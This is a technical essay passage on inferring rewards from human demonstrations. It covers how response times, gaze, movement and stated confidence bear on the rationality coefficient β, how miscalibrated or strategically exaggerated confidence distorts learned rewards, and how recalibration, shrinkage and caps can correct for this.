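In this model, treating a fast answer as a confident one and raising β is often a mistake. If the answer was fast because the gap is wide, the robot should raise Δ and leave β alone. If it was fast because the shopkeeper set a low boundary, the robot should lower β. The robot should raise β only if the shopkeeper takes in evidence unusually efficiently (high k), which makes the shopkeeper both faster and more reliable.

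Speed is also unrelated to whether an answer is right once the gap and the boundary are fixed. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the choice and its time are then statistically independent. If the shopkeeper answers one question a hundred times with the same care, the quick answers will be right no more often than the slow ones. Across different questions, quick answers will be right more often, because more of them come from questions with wide gaps. A robot that gave quick answers more weight would therefore favour easy questions, as it would if it weighted answers by stated certainty.

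Someone who clicks at random has no drift and a low boundary, so their answers are fast too. A robot cannot distinguish random clicking from a strong preference by a single fast answer, but it could by repeating questions, since a person with a strong preference would give the same answer each time.

### Learning the reward from answers and their times

Combining the two formulas gives a simple way to learn from times. If c is 1 when the person chooses the safe route and −1 when they choose the fast one, then

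Δ/a = (average of c) / (average decision time).

Consistent, quick answers imply a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio of choice consistency to response time to estimate how much each feature of an option matters. In its example, visitors to an online shop skip nearly every product. Their choices alone barely distinguish mild indifference from strong dislike, but a quick skip suggests dislike.

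Easy choices become much more useful when the robot also records response times. If the robot knows the boundary, the Fisher information about Δ in an answer and its time together equals the mean decision time in the model's units. At β = 1 and a 95% chance of choosing the better route, the answer alone carries 0.05 units of information, and adding the time raises this to 0.15. At 99.75%, adding the time multiplies the information by more than 30. In a near-tie, it adds almost nothing.

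Li and colleagues also found that response times improved their estimates for strong preferences and made little difference for weak ones. In simulations based on three real datasets, using response times reduced errors in finding a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of questioning time.

Their method averages repeated answers to the same question, whereas AI developers usually collect one answer, or a few, to each of many thousands of questions. Sawarni and colleagues adapted the idea to such data. The robot first makes rough estimates of the reward gap, r̃, and the mean decision time, t, for each question. It then looks for the reward gap r that minimises the average of

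(c − (T − t) r̃ − r t)²,

where T is the time the person actually took. The middle term corrects for errors in t. Suppose both rough estimates are 10% too high. Without the middle term, the final estimate of the gap would be about 9% too low. With it, the estimate is less than 1% too high, because the two errors multiply and their product is small.

The researchers proved that as rewards get larger, the error of the usual choice-only method grows exponentially, while their method's error grows much more slowly. Their method also outperformed the choice-only method in experiments with simple rewards, rewards defined by neural networks, and a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. But they simulated every response time, including those for the images, using the drift-diffusion model that their method assumes. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics but don't test whether people's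 response times follow the model. The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that adapts to new people from a few examples of their choices. It proves that choices alone cannot always reveal an unfamiliar person's reward, and that adding response times solves this problem, again assuming a drift-diffusion model of decisions.

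### Comparing times only within similar groups

Response times depend on much besides preference. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of roughly 500-word stories, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the data of one very fast annotator, whose training in rapid literary reading explained the speed. A robot that inferred strength of preference from raw times would have concluded that this person had unusually strong preferences.

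*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this error by comparing times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one annotator. It ranks the answers in each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to give the chosen option in each pair the higher reward, with wider gaps for faster answers. If the shopkeeper answers three questions in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the first should have the widest gap and the third the narrowest. The method uses only the order of the times, so it needs no formula linking seconds to reward. For a group with a single answer, it reduces to ordinary training on choices.

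In simulations where some groups responded more slowly than others, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary training to reach the same performance. A rival method that applied one formula to everyone's response times did worse than ignoring the times.

The researchers then tried real response times from MultiPref, the set of chatbot comparisons that Huang and colleagues used, but the times did not help. The annotators had also been rating the strength of each preference and writing justifications, which probably obscured any hesitation over the choice itself. Ranking comparisons by how much the annotators agreed raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking by whether annotators called a preference "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

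Response times in existing data may be a poor guide to confidence. Unless the developer timed the choice separately from reading and form-filling, the recorded time may mostly reflect those other tasks.

### When labellers want different things

Strong preferences can also get lost when a robot pools answers from people who disagree. Suppose seven of the shopkeeper's ten staff prefer the fast route by one unit, and the other three prefer the safe route by three units. On average, the safe route is better by 0.2 units. But if everyone has β = 1, only 47% of their choices will favour the safe route, so a robot that pools the choices will infer that the fast route is slightly better, and collecting more choices won't correct this.

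Response times can help recover the average reward gap, because the three who care most also answer fastest, in 1.5 seconds on average versus 2.3 for the others. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each answer from its response time, so that the weighted average of the choices equals the average reward gap. Quicker answers get larger weights. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which answer, and it works even if each person answers only once.

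The weights depend on the boundary, which the researchers estimate from the fastest answers. Very quick answers become rarer as the boundary rises, and in the limit the boundary affects how rare they are more than people's preferences do. The weakness of this method is that, in practice, the fastest answers may include accidental clicks.

The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged the results, then tried to recover this average from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the similarity to the average (1 would be perfect) was 0.998 when they included response times and 0.993 to 0.994 when they used choices alone. The improvement was small, and the result from choices alone was already good. The test was fair because the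 average they were trying to recover did not depend on response times.

These weights resemble confidence weights but measure how much people care rather than how reliable they are. The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious, so if the three quick members of staff were merely hasty, it would treat their haste as strong feeling and give them too much influence. If each answer were labelled with the person who gave it, the robot could reduce this error by estimating each person's boundary from their other answers.

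### Gaze and movement

Someone torn between two options may look back and forth between them. Uggeldahl and colleagues tested this in a choice experiment with one of the largest eye-tracking samples in the field. Choices with more gaze shifts had more unexplained variation, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for response time. People who take longer also have more time to look around, so gaze shifts may add little information beyond response time.

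Reading patterns are also hard to interpret. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of chatbot answers before choosing one. Annotators who read less of an answer were no more likely to disagree with others. The researchers also note that it is hard to tell whether disagreement comes from different opinions, low confidence or poor work.

Movement is more promising, particularly for demonstrations. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012) asked participants to decide which of two images contained an odd patch, answer by moving a marble into one of two holes, and then rate their confidence. Among the 13 participants analysed, more confident people tended to move faster, and each person tended to move faster when they felt more confident.

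The same 13 people then watched 390 clips of two other people doing the task and guessed how confident they were. The researchers had cut the thinking time from the clips, so the observers had only the movement to judge from. Their guesses tracked the confidence that the two performers had reported, and 12 of the 13 observers gave significantly higher ratings to faster movements. The guesses predicted whether an answer was correct better than chance, but less well than the performers' own ratings. In this task, at least, a robot would have learned more about whether an answer was correct by asking people how sure they were than by watching them.

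*Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution* tested 69 observers, including patients with movement disorders, and found that all of them took speed as a sign of confidence. They seemed to judge speed against their own. Observers who moved more slowly than the people in the clips tended to rate those people as more confident than themselves, and observers who moved faster tended to rate them as less confident. A robot that took speed as a sign of confidence would underestimate the confidence of a demonstrator whose hands are slow because of age or illness. It should compare each person's movements with that person's usual speed.

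People can also use other cues. In *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication* (Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues, 2020), pairs of women took turns judging which of two tones was higher while the partner guessed how confident they were. The partners guessed about as accurately as people judged their own confidence, and relied on different cues in different conditions. In one condition the partners could hear the tones, so they could judge how hard each question was. A robot that is still learning the reward lacks that advantage, because it doesn't yet know which choices are close.

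### What a pause means in a demonstration

The drift-diffusion model describes a single choice between two options. A demonstration involves making many choices and carrying them out, so a pause is harder to interpret. If the shopkeeper stops the robot for five seconds where the path forks, they may be torn between flowers and speed, planning the next ten turns, or lining up the joystick for a narrow gate.

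The robot should respond to a pause differently under each of these explanations. If the shopkeeper is torn, the two routes are probably close in value, and the choice is useful evidence about the trade-off between them. If the shopkeeper is planning, the next stretch may deserve a higher β, as with the cautious chooser in the table, who was both the slowest and one of the most reliable. If the gate is hard to steer through, small wobbles near it are poor evidence of preference, but the choice of route may still be sound. The robot should therefore lower β only for the wobbles, not after every pause.

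Tasks with a known reward could help separate the causes of a pause. If the shopkeeper pauses at the gate whatever reward the robot assigns, the pause is probably due to steering. If he or she pauses only when the assigned reward makes the routes nearly equal, the choice itself is the more likely reason. Pauses for planning should be longer before complicated stretches than before simple ones. The robot could also ask the shopkeeper to choose between the two routes on a screen, which removes the steering.

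The pace of the task matters too. Participants in Ghosal and colleagues' fast-moving grid had no chance to stop and think, so a lack of pauses would not have shown that they were confident.

### Inferring β from how well the robot can explain the input

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers β from the content of a demonstration instead of its timing. The robot assigns a probability to each combination of many possible rewards and values of β, then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. High values of β become more probable if the demonstration looks nearly optimal under some reward, and low values become more probable if it looks poor under every reward. The paper calls the inferred β "situational confidence".

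In the earlier park example with ten routes, eight of them detours, suppose the robot considers only flowers and speed. The shopkeeper takes the same detour three times to keep the robot away from a playground. Those demonstrations are about 22 times as probable at β = 0 as at β = 3, whether the robot assumes that flowers matter or that speed does. The inferred β therefore drops towards zero, and the robot's beliefs about flowers and speed don't change. This keeps it from drawing a false conclusion about either, but it still learns nothing about the playground.

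The researchers used 19 possible rewards and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They gave all the rewards the same overall size, as Ghosal and colleagues did. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The experiments used three features: how smoothly and efficiently the arm moved, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from the laptop. The researchers tried four situations.

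| What people tried to do | Did the robot know the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β and the correct reward for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β, with no reward favoured |
| The same, from a different starting point | No | For some demonstrations, high β and the wrong reward (avoid the laptop) |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

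The last two results show how the method can fail. From the new starting point, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot learned the wrong objective with high confidence. In the table task, the robot's formula rewarded lowering the cup immediately and then moving it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural, so the formula made them look careless even though they may have moved exactly as they intended.

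### Corrections that the robot should not learn from

Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Updating every combination of reward and β would take too long during a movement, so the robot uses a shortcut. It compares the push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = n / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

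where n is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets the cost of effort. If the person pushes the cup straight down, the robot can explain nearly all the effort as an attempt to bring it closer to the table, so β is high. If they twist the cup upright and happen to lower it slightly, most of the effort is unexplained and β is low.

The robot then converts β into the probability that the push concerns a feature it represents, using examples from 12 other people whom the researchers had told what to correct. It multiplies its usual update by roughly that probability, so the inferred β in effect becomes a demonstration weight.

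In a final study, another 12 people corrected the robot on four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its behaviour was closer to the goal with an estimated β than with a fixed one (p = 0.001), and when it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not feel that the robot understood them better or completed the task more successfully. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids a new mistake but doesn't fix the old one.

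### A missing feature or a doubtful person

Low situational confidence means that the robot cannot explain what the person did, but the person may have no doubts. Someone steering hot coffee away from their own lap is probably sure about it, and the shopkeeper who avoids the playground may be surer of that than of anything to do with flowers. If a designer treated the low β as self-doubt, the robot would keep ignoring what the person cared about most.

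Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. Repeated demonstrations can help. If the shopkeeper were choosing at random among ten routes, the chance of taking the same one three times running would be 1 in 100. Three identical detours therefore suggest a reason missing from the robot's features, or a false belief, such as thinking that a gate closes at five. Scattered routes would suggest noise. Giving the robot more features only partly solves the problem, because with enough features some reward will fit almost any single demonstration, and the robot may then be confident in the wrong reward, as it was with the laptop. The researchers recommend collecting more varied demonstrations, since a wrong reward is less likely to fit them all.

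Stated confidence could help here without being used as a weight. If the shopkeeper says "95% sure" about a route that fits none of the rewards the robot is considering, the robot has good reason to suspect a gap in its own model and ask what it is missing. If the shopkeeper is unsure about the route, noise is a more likely explanation, and another demonstration may be more useful than a question.

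## What miscalibrated confidence does to the learned reward

Someone who says they are "90% sure" may be right only 75% of the time. A robot that uses the 90% figure gives that person's choices too much weight. How much this distorts the learned reward depends on who else overstates their confidence, on which tasks they do so, and on whether people share the same mistake.

### From a stated probability to β

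When one route is better by one unit of reward, a person who picks it with probability p has

β = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is the log-odds of being right. A robot that takes reports at face value uses the stated confidence as p, so a report of 90% gives β = 2.20. If the person is right 75% of the time, the correct value is 1.10, and the robot gives each choice twice the proper weight. Three such choices of the same route should make the robot 96% sure of it, but make it 99.9% sure.

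Weighting votes by the same log-odds gives the right answer at least as often as any other rule, provided that voters err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Nitzan and Paroush proved this, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) builds on their proof. The proof assumes that each voter's true accuracy is known, but a voter's stated confidence may not match it.

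Errors near the top of the scale matter most. Raising a report from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to β, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. A report of 100% makes β infinite. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) apply the formula to groups of three in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*. They need a special convention for reports of 100%, under which one member who claims to be absolutely certain decides for everyone.

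One person who exaggerates their confidence can reverse the robot's conclusion. In the earlier example, three members of staff with β = 0.5 chose the safe route and one with β = 2 chose the fast one, so the robot gave the fast route a 0.62 probability of being better. Suppose the robot set β = 2 because the fourth person claimed to be 88% sure, but that person is right only 62% of the time, like the others. Their β should then be 0.5. With that correction, the safe route has a total weight of 1.5 against 0.5 for the fast route, and the probability that the fast route is better falls to 0.27.

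Real groups seem to be more cautious than the formula. Meyen and colleagues showed 21 students, in seven groups of three, rapid sequences of coloured disks and asked whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. After discussion, the groups were about as accurate as the formula applied to their members' private reports, but they weighted members more equally than the formula did and were less confident. This caution is sensible when members don't know how well calibrated the others are.

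### Exaggeration that everyone shares

If everyone exaggerates in the same way, the effect depends on the kind of exaggeration. The table shows three kinds for the same four members of staff, whose true coefficients are still 0.5 and 2.

| What everyone does to their confidence | β for each of the three | β for the fourth | Probability that the fast route is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports it accurately | 0.50 | 2.00 | 62% |
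| Doubles the log-odds | 1.00 | 4.00 | 73% |
| Adds ten percentage points | 0.96 | 3.93 | 74% |
| Adds 1 to the log-odds | 1.50 | 3.00 | 18% |

Doubling everyone's log-odds doubles the leading route's lead, so the robot becomes too sure but never changes its choice. Adding a constant to everyone's log-odds brings their weights proportionally closer together, and here it lets the three people outvote the fourth. The three are right 62% of the time but claim 82%, while the fourth is right 88% of the time but claims 95%. Real overconfidence looks more like this added constant than like doubling, with the least accurate people exaggerating most.

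More data partly corrects the effect of doubling β. With enough independent choices, the robot becomes nearly certain which route is better with or without the doubling, so its excess confidence stops mattering. But if the robot is estimating the size of the reward gap, it will settle on half the true value however many choices it sees. When the size of the reward is fixed in advance, too high a β can also make the robot reject the true reward, as with the distracted shopkeeper, and more data then makes the error worse.

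### Exaggeration that differs between people

Suppose a boastful courier and a modest one are both right 75% of the time, but the first says "90%" and the second says "60%". The robot gives them coefficients of 2.20 and 0.41, although both should have 1.10. In a vote between two routes, this mainly wastes data. When people are equally accurate, a weighted vote is about as reliable as an equal vote of

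(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

people, where wᵢ is the weight of person i. With 50 boastful couriers and 50 modest ones, the result is 68, so the robot loses about a third of its evidence. It can make up the loss by asking more people.

The error is permanent if the couriers judge different things. Suppose the boastful courier answers only questions about flowers, the modest one answers only questions about noise, and the reward gap is one unit in both. Each picks the better route 75% of the time. The robot divides the log-odds of those choices by the β it assigned to each courier, and infers a gap of 0.5 for flowers and 2.7 for noise. It concludes that noise matters more than five times as much as flowers, when they matter equally, and further answers make it more confident in that conclusion.

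Using the reports as demonstration weights would avoid the error. With β fixed at 1 for both couriers, the robot would infer a gap of 1.1 in each case, whatever the weights. The sizes would be slightly wrong, but the trade-off would be right. When calibration differs between people in unknown ways, it is therefore safer to use their confidence as a weight, although weighting cannot correct for real differences in β.

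### Hard tasks and misleading confidence

Calibration can also vary between tasks. The person described earlier was 70% confident but 55% right on hard questions, and 90% confident but 95% right on easy ones. Suppose these questions are choices between routes, the reward gap is always one unit, and the hard choices are hard for another reason, such as poor visibility. The correct coefficients are then 0.20 for hard choices and 2.94 for easy ones, but the coefficients calculated from the person's reported confidence are 0.85 and 2.20. With those, three hard choices are enough to outweigh an easy one, when it should take 15.

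If the robot is estimating the gaps instead, the hard choices look too inconsistent for someone with a β of 0.85, so it infers a gap of 0.24 for them, compared with 1.34 for the easy choices. It will therefore treat anything the person judges mostly in poor visibility as unimportant, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

Confidence that is unrelated to accuracy does limited damage to a vote. If people say "90%" or "60%" at random, the robot weights their choices at random, and 100 equally accurate choices are again worth about 68 weighted equally. But using the same random reports to set β can distort the reward. Suppose the true gaps are 1 for flowers and 3 for noise, and the person's true β is 1.10. With half the reports at each level, the robot infers gaps of about 0.6 and 3.1, so noise appears five times as important as flowers instead of three times.

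Weighting votes by confidence does the most harm when the more confident people are right less often. Suppose half the staff say "90%" and are right 40% of the time, while the other half say "60%" and are right 75% of the time. This could happen with one of Koriat's misleading questions, if the people who see through the trick remain unsure of themselves. Most of the staff are right, so an unweighted vote works, and it works better with more people. Weighting by confidence produces the wrong answer, and does so more reliably as more people vote.

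| Number of people | Counting heads is right | Weighting by stated confidence is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Under 1% |

### Which errors the theory forgives

Theorems about misspecification suggest that a wrong β is less worrying than almost any other mismatch between the robot's model of a person and the person's actual behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that sees exactly how often a person takes each action in each situation and finds a reward that explains it. If the person is Boltzmann-rational but the robot has the wrong β, the learned reward still ranks every possible policy in the right order. Skalse and Abate prove that no other error in the Boltzmann model has this guarantee. A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*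 (2024), reaches the same conclusion.

A weaker guarantee covers people whose choices are noisier in some situations than in others. As long as they take the best actions most often in every situation, the learned reward has the right optimal policies but may rank other policies wrongly. Similarly, in the examples with flowers and noise, the robot identified the better route in each question but got the trade-off between the two features wrong.

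These results assume unlimited data from a single pattern of behaviour. They don't cover several people with different coefficients, where a wrong β for one person changes how much the others count. They also don't cover a robot that has only a few responses and considers only rewards of a fixed size, the setting in which Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did real harm.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). An error in β leaves this distance at 0. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, which sets how much the person values later rewards, can raise it to 0.5, as can an arbitrarily small error about how actions change the environment. The 0.5 results are worst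 cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid them.

They also prove that a tiny change in observed behaviour can almost completely reverse the inferred reward. For example, someone with β = 0.01 who prefers the safe route by one unit will take it 50.25% of the time. If some small habit lowers that to 49.75%, the robot will infer the opposite preference. Such reversals are most likely to matter with very noisy demonstrators, because even their strong preferences barely affect their behaviour.

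Confidence reports can adjust only β, and under these theorems, reward inference tolerates errors in β. A shopkeeper who is short-sighted (has an unusual discount rate) or misinformed about the park may still be completely sure of the route, and neither problem shows up as a wrong β.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too prove that a very small error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward, but their proof uses an artificial demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe. They then exclude such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a sufficiently curved, concave function of the reward's parameters. Under this assumption,

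average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's predicted choices differ from the person's (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), and c is the minimum curvature.

With two routes, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), which equals the Fisher information. In the example of someone who says 90% and is right 75% of the time, D is 0.092. If the gap cannot exceed one unit in either direction, c is 0.23 and the theorem limits the error in the inferred gap to 0.9 units, compared with an actual error of 0.5. For a demonstrator with β = 0.1, c falls to about 0.0025 and the same mismatch could lead to an error roughly ten times as large, so an accurate model matters most for the noisiest demonstrators.

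Hong and colleagues tested the relationship with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate them, then had the robot infer what the players wanted under different assumptions about how they play, ranging from near-perfect play to this imitation. As the assumptions became more realistic, the robot's estimate improved steadily, with no sudden failures. But it had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate also object that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that nobody has shown how often the curvature assumption holds.

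### Mistakes that no value of β can express

The shopkeeper who wrongly thinks the park gate closes at five takes the long route on all ten evenings, although the direct route is better by one unit. If the shopkeeper is "90% sure" each time, the robot becomes practically certain that the long route is better. At β = 0.1, the robot assigns that conclusion a probability of 73% after ten evenings and more than 99.9% after a hundred. A negative β would correct this error, but it would also make the robot draw the wrong conclusions from all the shopkeeper's sensible choices.

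In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan measured the harm from treating systematic errors as noise. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events, each acting in 20 small, randomly generated environments. A robot then had to infer which of 64 candidate rewards each person had, and its score depended on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. When the robot modeled a biased person's errors as random noise, it could score worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial probabilities.

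Chan and colleagues set β to 10 for this comparison, so part of the harm may have come from assuming too little noise. At β = 0 the robot keeps its initial beliefs, so a low enough β can always limit the damage. Weighting by confidence is likely to raise β when many people share a mistake.

When the robot had the correct model of the bias, biased behaviour was often more useful than perfect behaviour. Every type of bias had some setting at which it revealed more about the reward than flawless planning did, except one based on prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses unequally. A flawless planner may do the same thing under many different rewards. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged in much the same way, which gave the robot almost no information. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left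 the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed, and their behaviour gave the robot about half the information it needed to identify the reward.

In many cases, an imperfect model of the bias still beat assuming plain noise, whether the robot assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. All the people were simulated, so the robot's list of possible biases was bound to contain something close to the true one. With real people, it is hard to know which biases to include.

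The robot's model leaves out the possibility that the shopkeeper has a false belief about the gate. If the model included it, the robot could interpret the evening detours as attempts to reach the customer by the quickest available route, and so learn that speed matters.

A robot can also be wrong about which options people think they have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who could not properly assess a cheaper product and bought one in flashier packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that people value flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Raising β because the shopper sounded sure would strengthen the error.

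Even perfectly calibrated people can make the robot overconfident if they share the same errors. If three members of staff are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their agreement should make the robot 96% sure. If all three rely on the same old map, it should be only 75% sure, because the second and third opinions add no information. Meyen and colleagues give a similar warning about radiologists who all examine one blurred X-ray. Each person's β is correct here, but the robot makes a mistake when it adds them up as if the opinions were independent. If it did this with thirty people who used the same map, it would be almost certain but still right only 75% of the time.

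More data can correct for a mistake if the demonstrators are correcting it too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that a robot can recover the sizes of the rewards from long-run choice frequencies if the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimate of the reward improves fast enough. The robot has to know β, and the person has to keep learning. For example, a shopkeeper who thinks the gate is closed after five, and so never walks past it then, will never learn that it is open.

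### Recalibrating one demonstrator

The most direct correction replaces the stated confidence with the person's record. Suppose the shopkeeper makes 120 choices in a task with known rewards, where one route is always better by one unit, and uses each of three confidence levels 40 times. The last column shows the range of β consistent with the record at the 95% level.

| Stated confidence | Right out of 40 | β at face value | Recalibrated β | Plausible range |
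|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 | 0.41 | 0.20 | −0.42 to 0.82 |
| 75% | 26 | 1.10 | 0.62 | −0.03 to 1.27 |
| 90% | 30 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.38 to 1.81 |

Suppose the shopkeeper, "90% sure", chooses the fast route, and three people with β = 0.5 choose the safe one. If the robot takes the 90% at face value, it gives the fast route a 67% probability of being better. After recalibration the probability is 40%, so the robot chooses the safe route instead. But the fast route is still more likely to be better if the shopkeeper's true β is above 1.5, which is well within the plausible range. The 40 choices are therefore enough to show that "90%" is an exaggeration, but not enough to determine which route the robot should take.

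About 20 choices at the 90% level would be just enough to reveal exaggeration of this size. The robot would need about 130 choices at that level alone to estimate β to within 0.4, and so distinguish 1.1 from 1.5. At 20 seconds a choice, this would take the shopkeeper about 45 minutes. Berend and Kontorovich's formula, which guarantees the same precision without the usual approximations, requires more than 2,200 choices. Their guarantee is deliberately conservative, but it shows how much evidence a reliable individual correction can require.

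The robot can save some effort by assuming that one factor corrects every level. *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making* uses a single factor, k, to predict a group's confidence from the sum of its members' log-odds. The same approach gives k = 0.51 for the shopkeeper's 120 choices. The plausible range for the 90% level narrows only slightly, to between 0.51 and 1.75, because the less confident choices provide little information about k. Estimating one factor for everyone would take far fewer choices from each person, but it would leave the boastful and modest couriers as far apart as before.

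Recalibration also works only if the known-reward tasks resemble the real ones. Otherwise, a correction estimated precisely from a long record can still be wrong for the real tasks.

### Shrinkage, caps and joint estimation

With only a few known answers, an individual record can be worse than no correction. Someone who says "90%" four times and is right each time has an observed accuracy of 100%, which implies an infinite β. Shrinkage avoids this by combining the person's record with the group's. If the person was right k times out of m, the weight that Berend and Kontorovich derive is

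ln[(a + k) / (b + m − k)],

where a and b act like right and wrong answers borrowed from the group. Suppose other people who say "90%" are right 70% of the time, and the robot treats this as worth ten answers, so that a = 7 and b = 3. The person with four right answers then gets a β of 1.30. For the shopkeeper, with 30 right out of 40, the formula gives 1.05, close to the individual value of 1.10.

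This weight is the best possible if people's accuracies follow the distribution that a and b describe, but it misjudges unusual people at first. Until their records are long enough, an exceptionally good courier will look ordinary and an exceptionally bad one will have too much influence.

Another option for short records is to weight people by their observed accuracy minus one half, which caps every weight at 0.5. Berend and Kontorovich compared this cautious rule with log-odds weights computed directly from the record, in simulations with five voters. When they chose the voters' accuracies to make the two rules differ as much as possible, log-odds did better once each voter had about 13 known answers. When they drew the accuracies at random, log-odds needed about 60. They also conjecture that, when accuracies are known, the group's accuracy under the cautious rule is never more than one-sixteenth,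 or about 6 percentage points, below its accuracy under log-odds.

Capping β doesn't require known answers. Suppose the robot caps everyone's β at 1, and the fourth member of staff claims 2 while the other three have 0.5.

| True β of the fourth person | Accuracy with no cap | Accuracy with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (as claimed) | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| 0.5 (same as the others) | 62.2% | 68.0% |

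The cap loses about 2 percentage points if the claim is true and gains about 6 if the person is only average. If these are the only two possibilities, the cap is worth having unless the robot gives the claim at least a 76% chance of being true. The cap keeps most of the benefit of listening to an expert, because the fourth person's choice still wins whenever at least one of the others agrees. But when the robot estimates the size of the gap, treating a true β of 2 as 1 doubles the estimate, so the cap works better on votes and demonstration weights than on the β used to infer reward sizes.

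In joint estimation, the robot tries to learn the reward, the noise and the meaning of the confidence reports from the same data. Ghosal and colleagues mention that a robot could fit β without known rewards by averaging over the rewards a person might have, but they did not test this. The robot could account for confidence by giving each reported level its own β and finding the reward and β values that together best explain all the choices. If confident choices agree with the best-fitting reward no more often than hesitant ones do, the robot learns to ignore confidence.

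Joint estimation can still work in the case where confidence pointed the wrong way. Half the staff said "90%" and were right 40% of the time, and the other half said "60%" and were right 75% of the time. With enough of their choices, and with β not allowed to be negative, the method would assign the confident half a β of 0 and the hesitant half a β of 1.10, and pick the right route. It succeeds because the hesitant people agree with each other more than the confident people do.

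Joint estimation can also fail because it relies on agreement. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both a reward and a model of the person's behaviour from one set of data. If all the staff wrongly think the gate closes at five, and the surest of them take the detour most consistently, joint estimation will rate the surest people as the most reliable. A task with a known reward would expose the mistake only if it included an evening trip through the gate.

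## When demonstrators gain by stating more confidence

Recalibration assumes that people report their confidence the same way on real tasks as on test tasks. A demonstrator who knows that the robot gives more weight to confident people could report accurately during the test and exaggerate later, on the tasks they care about. This is strategic confidence, which means stating more or less confidence than one feels in order to change the outcome.

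### Why the highest claim wins

Suppose the robot chooses between the safe route and the fast route by adding up β values, and sets each person's β from their stated confidence. Let S be the total from everyone else, with votes for the safe route counting as positive. Someone who votes for the safe route with a coefficient of β gets that route if

S + β > 0.

Raising the claim from β to β′ matters only if S lies between −β′ and −β, and then it changes the robot's choice from fast to safe. Whatever the others say, a higher claim therefore never hurts this person and sometimes helps, so their best policy is to claim the most that the scale allows.

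Of the ten staff, seven prefer the safe route and three prefer the fast one because they care more about speed. If all ten honestly say they are "73% sure", each has a β of 1, the safe route leads by 4, and the robot is 98% sure that it is better. If the three say "95%" instead, their β rises to 2.94 each, the fast route leads by 1.8, and the robot is 86% sure that the fast route is better. The seven can restore the majority's choice by also saying "95%", but the robot is then more than 99.99% sure, based on the same ten votes.

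Once every demonstrator claims maximum confidence, the reports carry no information, and a robot that models how people report would learn to ignore them. If the robot instead takes the reports at face value, it gives every demonstration the same maximum weight and becomes far too certain of the reward it infers.

The argument depends on people wanting different things. If the staff share one reward, err independently and differ only in how well they judge routes, honest log-odds weights give the group its best chance of finding the better route. A false report can only lower that chance, which would hurt the person making it as well as everyone else.

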